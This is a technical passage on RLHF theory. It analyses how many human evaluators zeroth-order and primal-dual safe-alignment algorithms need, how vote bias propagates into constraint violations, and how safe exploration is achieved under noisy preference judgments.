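In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the discount factor is 0.9 and returns can reach about 10, so L is about 22,000. With 256 evaluators, the largest panel they tested, their bound allows an average error of almost 4,600, although no error can exceed 20. Bringing the bound down to 20 would take about 43 million evaluators per query, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take 2.8 trillion. L₂ is about 485 million, so Chen and colleagues' bound on the bias reaches 0.1 at about 600 million evaluators. The bounds show how quickly errors shrink as M grows, but a team can't use them to decide how many evaluators to hire.

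### How the bias affects training

ZPG multiplies the average estimated return difference by d/μ, which also multiplies any bias in that estimate. With 100 parameters and μ = 0.1, the factor is 1,000, so a bias of 0.01 can change the gradient estimate by 10. Ordinary zeroth-order methods use a very small μ because the slope between two policies is closer to the true gradient when the policies are close together. Zhang and Ying choose a larger μ to limit the amplification, and let μ shrink only slowly as M and N grow.

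Their main theorem gives separate terms for the number of training steps T, the evaluator count and the number of pairs per step. Leaving out constants, the average squared length of the gradient is at most

$$\frac{Hd}{T}+\frac{d^2\sqrt{\ln M}}{\sqrt M}+\frac{Hd\sqrt d}{\sqrt N}$$

where H is both the length of a trajectory and the largest possible return. A gradient near zero means that no small change would improve the policy much, although a very different policy might still be better. Increasing N makes the last term as small as we like but leaves the middle one alone. To get the whole expression below a target ε, the total number of answers has to grow roughly with d⁸/ε⁵, so halving ε takes more than 32 times as many.

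Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a five-by-five grid where a simulated agent collects rewards and penalties over 20 moves, each with a 40% chance of going the opposite way. At each of 1,000 training steps, 1,000 simulated evaluators judged each of 1,000 pairs, for a total of a billion answers. The final policy had an average return of 1.94, slightly better than the 1.80 from training with a reward model (both ±0.09). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that also trains on preferences without a separate reward model, reached only −4.13. But the usual justification for DPO assumes that an action always has the same result, and Zhang and Ying deliberately made this untrue on the grid.

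Another comparison used panels of 1,000 and 100 evaluators with a different link function. ZPG's return was 2.13 with the larger panel and 2.02 with the smaller one. A variant that alters only some of the parameters at a time returned 1.90 with the larger panel and 2.16 with the smaller one. Neither panel was clearly better, but training fluctuated more with the smaller one. The theorem requires the number of evaluators, M, to be at least on the order of H², or 400 here, so these results are consistent with that requirement being very conservative.

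In another experiment, Zhang and Ying divided 1,000 evaluators among several parallel copies of the training process, for example five groups of 200. Training was faster, but this time the resulting policy was worse, which they attribute to the greater bias from having fewer votes per pair. None of these tests used panels of three to five people, the size that dataset projects commonly pay for.

Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of human answers required may make the method impractical. They suggest reusing answers from earlier steps or replacing people with AI judges, although judges that share errors could leave much of the bias in place.

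### Estimating only which policy is better

ZPG also requires a known link function. If real evaluators follow a different curve from the assumed one, adding more of them makes the vote share more accurate, but ZPG still converts it into the wrong difference. *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) introduces ZSPO, which avoids the conversion by estimating only the sign of the difference in value between the two policies.

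Like ZPG, ZSPO first shifts the policy's parameters in a random direction v. It samples a batch of D trajectories from both the original and the altered policy and asks one evaluator which batch is better overall. It makes N such comparisons, each with new batches, and takes a majority vote. If most evaluators preferred the altered policy, the parameters move by a fixed multiple of v. If most preferred the original, they move the same distance in the opposite direction. On average, this raises the expected return, because a small step along v improves the policy exactly when v points partly in the direction of the gradient.

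This method doesn't need several votes on the same pair, since it never converts a vote share into a score difference. Errors on different comparisons can therefore cancel out in the majority vote. The method still assumes that evaluators' chance of preferring a batch rises with its average return, and that they treat the two batches symmetrically. Evaluators who notice a better output more easily when they see it first violate the second assumption, although showing the batches in random order would restore the symmetry on average.

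The harder requirement is that evaluators judge whole batches. Suppose the altered policy is one point safer in four out of five pairs and five points less safe in the fifth. It is 0.2 points less safe on average, but with one trajectory per batch, it would get 58.6% of votes under the Bradley-Terry model. With many votes, the majority would therefore almost always pick the less safe policy. With four trajectories per batch, the bad cases count for more in each comparison, and the altered policy's share falls to 47.3%. The majority then favours the safer policy, though it needs about 940 votes to be right 95% of the time.

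Zhang and Ying call this limit distinguishability. It is the smallest gap in value between two policies that evaluators can reliably detect from batches of a given size, and Zhang and Ying prove that it shrinks at least roughly as fast as H/√D. Larger batches help only while evaluators can keep track of them. With a batch size of 16, an evaluator would have to read 32 conversations before casting one vote.

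They also suggest asking several evaluators about each comparison and taking the majority vote, which acts like a single, more skilled evaluator. This reduces random errors but can worsen the problem with small batches. In the example with one trajectory per batch, a large panel would almost always judge each pair correctly, so the altered policy would win 80% of the comparisons instead of 58.6%.

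ZSPO's guarantee improves at about the same rate as ZPG's. Its error terms shrink with the fourth root of N and D, while ZPG's shrink with the square root of N and M, but ZSPO's bound is on the length of the gradient and ZPG's is on the square of that length. With either method, halving the bound on the length takes about four times as many training steps and 16 times as many comparisons per step. ZPG also needs about 16 times as many evaluators per pair, and ZSPO needs batches about 16 times as large, so the total amount of reading grows roughly a thousandfold. ZSPO replaces many votes on one pair of trajectories with one vote on many trajectories, which doesn't necessarily reduce the amount that people have to read. Like ZPG, it is only guaranteed to approach a policy that small changes can't improve.

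ZSPO also discards the size of the difference, which safety training needs. Suppose a change to the policy adds 3 points of helpfulness but loses 1 point of safety, and the penalty weight on safety is 2. The change is worth making, because 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. Using only the signs gives 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, so training moves the policy in the wrong direction. ZSPO was designed for a single objective, so adapting it to a safety constraint would require another way to compare the sizes of the two effects.

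Zhang and Ying tested ZSPO on a similar grid with 10 moves, using simulated evaluators who followed either a logistic or a linear link. The competing methods, including ZPG, always assumed a logistic link, and Zhang and Ying report that ZSPO performed better when this assumption was wrong. However, they used one trajectory per batch and 100 evaluators per pair, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether real people could compare large batches.

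## Evaluator count, optimality gap and constraint violation

ZPG and ZSPO train a policy for a single objective. When training must also satisfy a safety constraint, evaluators' errors can make the policy less helpful, less safe, or both. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published two algorithms that learn directly from vote shares under such a constraint, and proved how the optimality gap and the constraint violation depend on the number of evaluators.

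### The penalty weight

Both algorithms combine helpfulness and safety in a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$V_r(\pi)+\lambda\,(V_g(\pi)-b)$$

Here λ is the penalty weight, the number of points of reward worth giving up for one more point of safety. At every training step, evaluators compare pairs of trajectories for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and judge whether single trajectories are safe. The comparisons determine how the policy changes. The absolute judgments determine only how λ changes:

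$$\lambda_{t+1}=\operatorname{Proj}_{[0,\lambda_{\max}]}\left(\lambda_t-\eta_2\,\hat h_t\right)$$

In this formula, ĥ is the constraint margin estimated from the absolute judgments, η₂ is a step size, and Proj moves λ to the nearest end of its permitted range if the update takes it outside that range. If the estimated margin is −0.4 and η₂ is 0.5, λ rises by 0.2 and the next policy update puts more weight on safety.

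The upper limit on λ depends on how easy the constraint is to meet. Liu and colleagues assume that at least one policy is safe by a margin of ξ, and set λ_max to 2/((1 − γ)ξ). With γ = 0.9, returns span at most 10 points, so reaching that margin lowers reward by at most 10 points. If ξ is 0.5, the optimal λ is therefore at most 20, and λ_max is twice that, or 40. If no policy can be safe by more than 0.05, λ_max rises to 400, and the constants in the error bounds rise with it.

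### NPGPD-HF compares every action

The first algorithm is the natural policy gradient primal-dual method from human feedback, or NPGPD-HF. It estimates the advantage of every action in every state, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the policy throughout. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each state, sample N trajectories that follow the policy from the start. For each action in that state, sample N trajectories that begin with the action and then follow the policy.
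2. Pair each trajectory that begins with a chosen action with one that doesn't. Ask M evaluators which is more helpful and which is more harmless.
3. Turn each vote share into an estimated difference in returns with the inverse link function, and average over the N pairs. This gives a reward advantage Â_r and a safety advantage Â_g for every action.
4. Sample N more trajectories from ordinary starting states, and ask M evaluators whether each one is safe. The answers give ĥ.
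5. Update the policy and λ.

The policy update multiplies each action's probability by a factor and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\text{new probability}\;\propto\;\text{old probability}\times e^{\,\eta_1 C/(1-\gamma)}$$

Here η₁ is a step size and C is the action's combined advantage, which is Â_r plus λ times Â_g. Suppose an action gains 0.3 points of reward and loses 0.1 points of safety. When λ is 2, its combined advantage is 0.1 and training makes it more likely, but when λ is 4, the combined advantage is −0.1 and training makes it less likely. These changes are large because the theorem for this algorithm sets η₁ to 2 ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, a combined advantage of 0.1 multiplies an action's odds by 16 relative to an action with no advantage.

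This method requires evaluators to vote on every action in every state, and a way to restart the interaction from any state. That is feasible in a small test problem, but for a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, a single position in a conversation would require 50,000 sets of comparisons.

### ZPGPD-HF compares two policies

The second algorithm, ZPGPD-HF, adds a safety constraint to ZPG. It again samples N pairs of trajectories, with one trajectory in each pair from the current policy and the other from a slightly altered copy, both starting from the same state. M evaluators compare the two for helpfulness and harmlessness. M evaluators also judge whether the current policy's trajectory is safe. The comparisons give one gradient estimate for reward and one for safety, and the algorithm updates the policy along the reward estimate plus λ times the safety estimate.

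The paper's test problem has 10 states and four actions, so it has 40 state-action pairs. NPGPD-HF needs 2 × 40 × NM votes for its comparisons and NM for its absolute judgments, or 81NM votes per step. ZPGPD-HF needs 3NM votes per step, regardless of the number of states and actions. The table shows the smallest possible case, N = 1.

| Evaluators per query (M) | Votes per step, NPGPD-HF | Votes per step, ZPGPD-HF |
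|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,296 | 48 |
| 64 | 5,184 | 192 |
| 256 | 20,736 | 768 |

ZPGPD-HF is 27 times cheaper per step here, but each step tests only one random direction in a 40-dimensional space. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, so after a random change to a copy of the policy, the probabilities in a state generally no longer sum to 1. The algorithm corrects the main policy after each update, but not the altered copy.

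### How errors in absolute judgments cause violations

Suppose the estimated margin is too high by δ on average. When the policy is exactly at the threshold, the estimate is +δ, so λ falls and training trades safety for reward. λ stops falling when the estimated margin reaches zero, at which point the true margin is −δ, and training for longer doesn't correct this. If the estimate is too low by δ, the policy ends up safer and less helpful than it needs to be.

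For a small error, the effect on reward is about λ* × δ, where λ* is the value of λ at the correct solution. With λ* = 2 and δ = 0.3, the policy breaks the constraint by 0.3 and earns about 0.6 more reward than the best safe policy. A team that measured only reward would mistake this error for an improvement.

λ can compensate for some mistakes in the harmlessness comparisons, so these can be less serious than mistakes in the absolute judgments, which nothing in the loop compensates for. If the comparisons understate every safety difference by half, the policy initially gives safety too little weight. The absolute judgments then show a violation, and λ rises to twice its normal value, which cancels the understatement.

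It may therefore be worth giving the absolute judgments a larger panel than the comparisons. In the test problem, absolute judgments account for only one in 81 of NPGPD-HF's votes, so using ten times as many evaluators for them would increase the total by 11%. For ZPGPD-HF, where they account for a third of the votes, the same change would quadruple the total. Larger panels would reduce errors from having few votes, but not errors from evaluators sharing a misunderstanding of where the threshold lies.

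The algebra behind this is short. λ starts at zero and each step lowers it by η₂ĥ, or raises it if ĥ is negative. If λ never reaches its upper limit, adding up the T updates gives

$$\text{average shortfall in safety}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_T}{\eta_2 T}+\varepsilon_c$$

where ε_c is a bound on the average error in the estimated margin. With the step size in the theorem for NPGPD-HF, which is (1 − γ)/√T, the first term shrinks as training continues. The second does not. Liu and colleagues bound it by

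$$\varepsilon_c=\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}+L\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{M}}+\frac{2G}{M^2}$$

The first part is the error from showing evaluators only H steps of an endless interaction. The other two parts are the previous section's bound on the evaluator error. L is the steepest slope of the inverse link, and G is the largest possible return.

The published proofs use a longer argument that allows for the upper limit on λ. Their bound on the optimality gap includes ε_c multiplied by λ_max. Both proofs of the violation bound include 2λ_max ε_c in one inequality but omit it from a later one. Restoring it adds 4ε_c to that bound, which makes the constant larger but doesn't change how fast the bound shrinks.

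### The two theorems

For NPGPD-HF, Liu and colleagues bound the optimality gap and the constraint violation by the same expression, up to constants:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+L\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{M}}+\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the optimisation error, which remains because training stops after T steps. Halving it takes four times as many training steps. The second is the evaluator error, which only a larger M reduces. The last is the truncation error, which soon becomes negligible as evaluators are shown longer trajectories. With γ = 0.9, it is 1.2 for trajectories of 20 steps, 0.15 for 40 and 0.002 for 80.

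For ZPGPD-HF, the main text gives the optimality gap as at most a constant times

$$\frac{d}{T^{1/4}}+d^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{M}}+d^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}}$$

where d is the number of combinations of state and action. The bound on the violation is the same except that the middle term contains (ln M/M)^{1/4} instead of the square root. Every term is larger than its counterpart for NPGPD-HF, and halving the optimisation error now takes 16 times as many steps. In the test problem, d^{3/2} is 253. Even with 80-step trajectories, this makes the last term 11.8, which exceeds the largest possible return.

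The proof in the appendix supports the quarter power for both the gap and the violation. It splits the error in the estimated gradient into parts that depend on μ, the distance between the policy and its altered copy. Let E be the bound on the evaluator error for one query, which is roughly L√(2 ln M/M). Leaving out truncation, the error in the gradient is at most

$$\frac{\mu L' d}{2}+\frac{d}{\mu}E$$

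where L′ limits how quickly the gradient can change. As with ZPG, a large μ makes the first part worse and a small μ makes the second part worse. Liu and colleagues balance the two by making μ proportional to √E, which leaves a total error proportional to √E. Since E already contains a square root, its own square root contains (ln M/M)^{1/4}.

This gradient error enters the bounds on both the optimality gap and the constraint violation. The last line of the proof for the gap nevertheless has the half power, which is probably a slip because the same line correctly takes the square root of the truncation error.

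| Evaluators (M) | Half power, √(ln M/M) | Quarter power, (ln M/M)^{1/4} |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Going from 16 evaluators to 256 reduces the evaluator term by 65% with the half power and by only 41% with the quarter power.

With returns up to 10 and 256 evaluators, this theorem's formula for μ gives about 68. A move of that length would typically change each of the 40 action probabilities by about 11. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a developer would have to choose μ some other way. The theorem also requires the initial policy to earn no more reward than the best safe policy, but the proof works only if it earns at least as much. A helpful but unsafe model could meet the proof's condition, but a model that refuses everything could not.

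Both bounds probably understate the value of using more pairs per comparison. The number of pairs, N, appears only in a term that shrinks as T grows, which would imply that one pair is enough. For the policy update, the proofs include only the average error of the estimates, as if random errors cancelled out. But the new policy depends on those same errors, since an action that looks good by luck becomes more likely. With NPGPD-HF's step size in the test problem, overestimating an advantage by 0.2 multiplies the action's odds by 256. Zhang and Ying's theorem for ZPG, by contrast, has a separate term that shrinks only as N grows.

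### The bounds under a fixed budget

Liu and colleagues show that if H grows in proportion to log T and M in proportion to T log T, the whole bound on NPGPD-HF's optimality gap shrinks like 1/√T. They don't state the bound in terms of the total number of votes, B, but it can be derived from this result. For a fixed N, each step uses a number of votes proportional to M, so B grows like T × T log T. Ignoring logarithms, T grows like √B, so the bound shrinks like B^{−1/4}. Doubling the votes cuts the bound by about 16%, and halving the bound takes 16 times as many votes.

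The same calculation for ZPGPD-HF depends on which power of ln M/M is right. The table assumes that a team divides its votes between training steps and evaluators so that the bound shrinks as fast as possible. For comparison, the first row shows the standard error of a simple average of independent votes.

| Quantity | Shrinks like | Reduction from doubling the votes | Votes needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
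| Standard error of a simple average | B^{−1/2} | 29% | 4 times |
| NPGPD-HF, gap and violation | B^{−1/4} | 16% | 16 times |
| ZPGPD-HF, gap with the half power | B^{−1/6} | 11% | 64 times |
| ZPGPD-HF, gap and violation with the quarter power | B^{−1/8} | 8% | 256 times |

These rates describe upper bounds, so real errors may fall faster. They also count votes rather than reading time, which increases with trajectory length.

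Liu and colleagues suggest starting with short trajectories and few evaluators, and using more of both later in training. Their theorem doesn't cover a panel that changes size during a run. If the evaluator error at each step is proportional to 1/√M, a constant panel gives the lowest average error for a given number of votes. A panel that grows steadily from near zero to 200 evaluators uses as many votes as a constant panel of 100, but its average error is 41% higher. Its error at the final step is 29% lower, so growing the panel makes sense only if the error in the last policies matters more than the average error.

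### The simulation with 16, 64 and 256 evaluators

Liu and colleagues tested both algorithms on one randomly generated problem with 10 states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Each action can lead to any state, with random probabilities that tend to be fairly even. Trajectories lasted 80 steps. Simulated evaluators voted independently, following the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons and a logistic curve for absolute judgments. The researchers calculated each policy's true returns exactly, so testing the policies added no error to the results.

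With NPGPD-HF, the optimality gap fell quickly and then levelled off. Most of the improvement came from going from 16 evaluators to 64, and the results for 64 and 256 were nearly identical. The constraint violation fell at about the same rate with all three panel sizes. ZPGPD-HF improved much more slowly, and its optimality gap stayed markedly larger with 16 evaluators. Its constraint violation ended at about the same level with 64 evaluators as with 256.

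The violation may have depended so little on M because of the test problem. With a small panel, the inverse link exaggerates how far safe trajectories are above the threshold and how far unsafe ones are below it. These errors cancel if a policy's trajectories are spread evenly around the threshold, but not if most are slightly safe and a few are very unsafe, as in the previous section's example, where four evaluators per conversation made an unsafe policy look safe. A randomly generated problem with fairly even transitions is unlikely to contain rare, very unsafe trajectories, so the result may not apply to problems that do.

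The scale of the returns also matters. Liu and colleagues drew the rewards and safety scores at random between 0 and 1, rescaled them by an unstated amount, and set the threshold at 0.55. Without rescaling, typical safety returns would be around 5 and almost any policy would be safe, so the rescaled returns were probably much smaller, perhaps between 0 and 1. On that scale, L is 5.1, compared with 22,000 for returns up to 10. Panels of 16 would already have little bias, with estimates averaging 0.47 for a true difference of 0.5. Longer conversations with larger differences in safety could need many more evaluators.

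More votes also reduce random noise, so the benefit of a larger M may not come from lower bias. The paper doesn't give N or the number of training steps. Assuming the same N, the runs with 256 evaluators used 16 times as many votes per step as those with 16. If N was small, adding pairs might have helped ZPGPD-HF as much as adding evaluators. In a problem like this, with a policy that acts at random, randomness later in the two trajectories typically affects the difference in returns more than three times as much as the first action does, and only more pairs can average it out.

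The plateau in NPGPD-HF's gap may also come from how Liu and colleagues calculated the best achievable reward. They report using value iteration, a standard algorithm that normally finds the best policy without considering constraints. If they used it that way, the reported gap includes the reward that even the best safe policy has to give up, and adding evaluators would not remove that part.

Real evaluators would also differ from the simulated ones. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, increasing the panel from 16 to 64 would add the equivalent of only 2.4 independent people, so it would help much less than in the simulation. The algorithms also knew the exact link function that generated the votes. The smallest panel had 16 people, so the experiment provides no evidence about the panels of one to five that are common in datasets.

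### The average policy and the final policy

Both theorems bound averages over all T training steps. If a policy is one point on the safe side of the threshold for the first half of training and one point on the unsafe side for the second half, the average violation is zero, although the final policy is unsafe. The proofs also average over repeated training runs before comparing the result with the threshold, so a safe run can offset an unsafe one. A developer could achieve the average by keeping all T policies and choosing one at random for each conversation, but in practice developers deploy the last one.

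Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show why the last policy can be much worse than the average. In their simplest example, x is updated to increase the product xy and y is updated to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both take ordinary gradient steps of size α at the same time, the distance of (x, y) from the solution is multiplied by √(1 + α²) at every step. With α = 0.1, the point (x, y) circles the solution and is about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps. The policy and the penalty weight λ can circle each other in the same way, with λ rising while the policy is unsafe and falling once the policy has become too cautious.

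Li and colleagues propose damping the circling by predicting the next gradient and correcting each update accordingly. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if training can adjust every response probability freely. If the policy has limited parameters, as a neural network does, the last policy converges to a region around the best one. The size of that region depends on errors in the reward estimates and on what the network can represent. Their method uses fitted reward models, so their results don't show how many evaluators Liu and colleagues' algorithms would need for a safe final policy.

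### Learning from a fixed dataset

Large panels are needed because each query's votes are converted into a score difference separately. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) instead fit reward models to a fixed dataset in which each pair has one vote from a target population and one from a protected group. They then maximise the target population's expected reward while keeping the protected group's above a minimum, so a minority can have its own constraint instead of being outvoted. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

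They assume that each population's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and find the weights that make the observed votes most probable. With N pairs, the error in any response's estimated reward is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon=L_B\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{N s}}$$

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and s measures coverage. To calculate s, take the differences between the features of the two responses in each pair. Their average square in any one direction shows how much the pairs reveal about that direction, and s is the value for the direction they reveal least about. If no pair differs in how well it handles, say, medical emergencies, s is zero and no number of votes on those pairs can determine the weight of that feature.

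The factor L_B is e^{2B} + 2 + e^{−2B}, where B is the largest possible reward. It has the same form as L in the bounds of Liu and colleagues, so fitting a model does not remove the exponential constant. But the error shrinks as N grows, even when each population gives only one vote per pair. Doubling the number of pairs cuts ε by 29%, compared with 16% from doubling the votes for NPGPD-HF. The optimisation steps also need no new votes.

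The two populations' errors have different effects. If ε₁ is the error for the target population and ε₂ for the protected group, the guarantees after T steps are

$$\text{violation}\le\varepsilon_2+\frac{\hat L R}{T+1},\qquad \text{gap}\le\min\left\{2\varepsilon_1,\frac{\varepsilon_1^2}{2\eta}\right\}+R\,\varepsilon_2$$

where R is an upper limit on the penalty weight, L̂ limits how fast the constraint margin changes as that weight changes, and η is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. With both errors at 0.1, η = 0.3 and R = 5, the target population's votes add 0.017 to the bound on the gap and the protected group's add 0.5. A team that can afford more votes from only one group should therefore usually choose the group whose welfare is the constraint.

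Latham and Moharrami offer a conservative version for teams that can't accept a violation of ε₂. It raises the minimum by ε₂ before training, so its policy meets the original constraint with high probability, but the possible loss of reward is larger. If the data are too poor to identify any policy that meets the raised minimum, the algorithm stops without returning one.

Good coverage is hard to achieve with many features, because under the paper's assumptions the coverage s can't exceed 2/d, where d is the number of features. With the 768 features used in one experiment and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the paper's simplest condition requires about 132,000 pairs even at the best possible coverage. The PKU-SafeRLHF data in that experiment has about 74,000 training pairs. A sharper condition in the paper can require fewer pairs, depending on the data.

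They also ran a simulation with 100 prompts, 10 possible responses to each, and up to 3,000 comparisons. Because they had generated the true rewards, they could measure the true optimality gap and constraint violation, and both fell towards zero as they added comparisons. The test on PKU-SafeRLHF is less informative. They maximised safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, the reverse of Safe RLHF, and the policy could only choose between the two recorded responses to each prompt. The estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 to 0.001 on the training data and to zero on the test data. They evaluated the policy with the same reward models they had used to guide it, so the result doesn't show that people would have found its choices safe or helpful.

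The method also needs a meaningful minimum, which would have to come from absolute judgments or another source besides the comparisons. If the true rewards are not a weighted sum of the chosen features, some error will remain however many pairs the team collects. Liu and colleagues avoid that problem because they don't fit reward models.

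## Keeping every training policy safe when judgments are noisy

When training collects new votes at every step, evaluators read the output of a policy that is still learning. The theorems of Liu and colleagues bound only the average over all training steps, so many policies along the way could still be unsafe. Chen and colleagues designed their method, zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient (ZO-LBPG), to keep the policy safe at every step using only evaluators' votes. It did so in their tests, but the policies it produced were less helpful.

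### Safety on average and safety at every step

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses the term "error cancellations" for cases where safe policies offset unsafe ones, and describes a stricter measure that adds up only the violations. If the constraint margin alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 over 1,000 steps, the ordinary total is zero, but the stricter total is 50.

In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) don't consider such cancellation safe in practical applications. They give an algorithm whose stricter total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes produce about ten times as much violation. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) prove that a primal-dual method can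 also make this total grow more slowly than the number of episodes. These results limit how much violation accumulates, but individual policies can still be unsafe.

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) sets a higher standard, called safe exploration, which requires every policy that training produces to meet every constraint. The paper's method needs explicit reward and safety scores, which human evaluators don't provide. Chen and colleagues adapted it to votes and extended the requirement to the altered copies of the policy that zeroth-order methods use, because evaluators read the copies' outputs too, and a copy can be unsafe even when the main policy is safe.

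This standard matters most when people other than the evaluators might see the outputs, for example if a company tests unfinished versions of a chatbot on its customers. It applies only to expected safety, so a policy that meets it can still occasionally produce a harmful output.

### How ZO-LBPG takes a step

ZPGPD-HF, the zeroth-order method of Liu and colleagues, raises its penalty weight λ only after the estimated margin becomes negative. ZO-LBPG reacts before that happens. It has no λ and instead maximises

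$$V_r(\pi)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln h_i,\qquad h_i=V_{g_i}(\pi)-b_i$$

where m is the number of constraints, h_i is the margin on constraint i, and η is a small constant. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls without limit as a margin approaches zero. In the gradient of this expression, the safety gradient for constraint i has a weight of η/h_i. With η = 0.05, one point of safety is therefore worth 0.1 points of reward at a margin of 0.5, one point at a margin of 0.05, and five points at a margin of 0.01.

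Training starts from a policy that the team already knows to be safe. Each step then works as follows:

1. Sample N_c trajectories from the current policy. For each constraint, ask M_c evaluators whether each trajectory is safe. Convert the vote shares into scores with the inverse link function, using the tangent extension described earlier, and average them to estimate the margin.
2. Subtract a confidence width, w_c, from each estimate. If the estimate is 0.30 and the width is 0.14, the algorithm acts as if the margin were 0.16, which makes the barrier push harder.
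3. Create N altered copies of the policy, each a distance μ away in its own random direction. Sample one trajectory from each copy and pair it with one from the current policy. Ask M evaluators which is more helpful, and M evaluators per constraint which is more harmless.
4. Use these comparisons to estimate the reward and safety gradients, and add them up with the barrier weights.
5. Move the policy in the resulting direction, but limit the step so that no margin can shrink by more than half of its lower estimate.

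For the last part, the algorithm needs to know how quickly each margin could fall. Let h be the lower estimate of a margin, β an upper estimate of how fast that margin changes in the chosen direction, and M_V a limit on how sharply that rate can itself change. The length of the step is then at most

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{M_V h}+2\beta}$$

With h = 0.16, β = 0.3 and M_V = 0.5, the policy can move by 0.18, which lowers the margin by at most 0.063. A second limit keeps the step small enough to improve the barrier objective. The algorithm also keeps μ small enough that the altered copies stay safe.

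ZPGPD-HF tests one random direction per step. Its gradient estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong at any single step, so it cannot certify that a particular step is safe. ZO-LBPG averages over separate directions within each step, so its estimate gets more accurate as N grows.

ZO-LBPG also generates both trajectories in a pair from the same random numbers, so they are identical until the two policies first choose different actions. This removes much of the noise from chance differences between trajectories. It doesn't remove the noise in the votes, because evaluators who compare two identical texts have to guess. The published algorithm still collects votes on identical texts, but a developer could skip them and record a difference of zero.

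### Where the number of evaluators matters

The confidence width for a margin has three parts:

$$w_c=\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}+\frac{L_2}{8M_c}+(G+L)\sqrt{\frac{2\iota}{N_c}}$$

The first part of the width accounts for the unseen remainder of each trajectory, the second for the bias from converting vote shares into scores, and the third for random error. The third part includes a factor ι that rises slowly as the team demands more confidence. Sampling more trajectories shrinks only the third part, so if M_c is too small, the width stays large however many trajectories people judge.

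The same holds for M and N in the comparisons. As in ZPG, the estimate there also multiplies both bias and noise by d/μ, where d is the number of policy parameters.

Errors in the margins are more harmful than errors in the gradients because the barrier divides by the margin. The table shows how much two small errors change one barrier term, with η = 0.05 and a safety gradient of length 1.

| True margin | Gradient wrong by 0.01 | Margin estimated 0.01 too low |
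|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 2.5 |

The effect of a gradient error is proportional to 1/h, while the effect of a small error in the margin is proportional to 1/h². To reduce the optimality gap to about ε, η must be proportional to ε, which lets the policy move closer to the boundary. The gradients must then be accurate to within about ε, and the margins to within about ε².

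This requires M_c to grow like ε⁻², because the bias in a margin is proportional to 1/M_c, and N_c to grow like ε⁻⁴, because the random error is proportional to 1/√N_c. For the comparisons, the distance μ has to be about ε/d, which amplifies the bias by d²/ε, so M has to grow like d²ε⁻².

| Quantity | Absolute judgments | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators per query | ε⁻² | d²ε⁻² |
| Trajectories or pairs per step | ε⁻⁴ | d³ε⁻³ |
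| Training steps | ε⁻² | ε⁻² |
| Total votes | ε⁻⁸ | d⁵ε⁻⁷ |

These orders leave out constants and logarithms. Halving ε requires four times as many evaluators per query, 256 times as many absolute judgments in total, and 128 times as many comparisons. The same argument would require M_c to grow like ε⁻⁴ and the total number of absolute judgments like ε⁻¹⁰ if it used Zhang and Ying's 1/√M bound instead of the 1/M bound for the tangent extension.

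### The price of human feedback

Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs about ε⁻⁶ trajectories when training receives explicit scores. ZO-LBPG needs a similar number when ε is very small, but each trajectory also needs about ε⁻² evaluators. Chen and colleagues call this extra factor the "price of human feedback".

Ni and Kamgarpour compare their method with an earlier one that needs about ε⁻⁴ samples but guarantees zero violation only on average. Requiring every policy to be safe therefore increases the number of samples needed by a factor of ε⁻², and replacing scores with votes adds another.

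Any realistic policy would probably need more votes than this, because the factor of ε⁻² covers only the absolute judgments. Ignoring constants, the comparisons need more votes than the absolute judgments whenever d⁵ is greater than 1/ε. Even with eight parameters, d⁵ is 32,768, so the absolute judgments would need more votes only for an ε below 0.00003. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the comparison votes by 32, which would make the method too expensive for anything like a full language model.

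The hidden constants also grow very quickly with the number of constraints. The theorem guarantees that no margin falls below cη, where c depends exponentially on the number of constraints, m. With η = 0.05, this guaranteed minimum is at most 0.004 for one constraint and 0.0000005 for three.

### The synthetic test

Chen and colleagues first compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF on a small random problem with six states, three actions and 18 parameters. It had three safety constraints, each requiring an expected return of at least 3 on a scale up to 6.67. Actions with high rewards tended to be less safe. The best safe policy earned 5.31 with no margin on any constraint, while the best policy without constraints earned 5.88 and violated all three. Both methods started from a policy that chose actions at random, which earned 3.87 and had margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26.

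Simulated evaluators voted independently, following the Bradley-Terry model. In the low-noise runs, 64 evaluators answered each query, and every step used 1,024 comparison pairs and 2,048 trajectories for absolute judgments. The high-noise runs used eight evaluators, 256 pairs and 512 trajectories. Each setting had ten runs of 2,000 steps. ZO-LBPG therefore used about 1.3 billion votes per low-noise run and 41 million per high-noise run.

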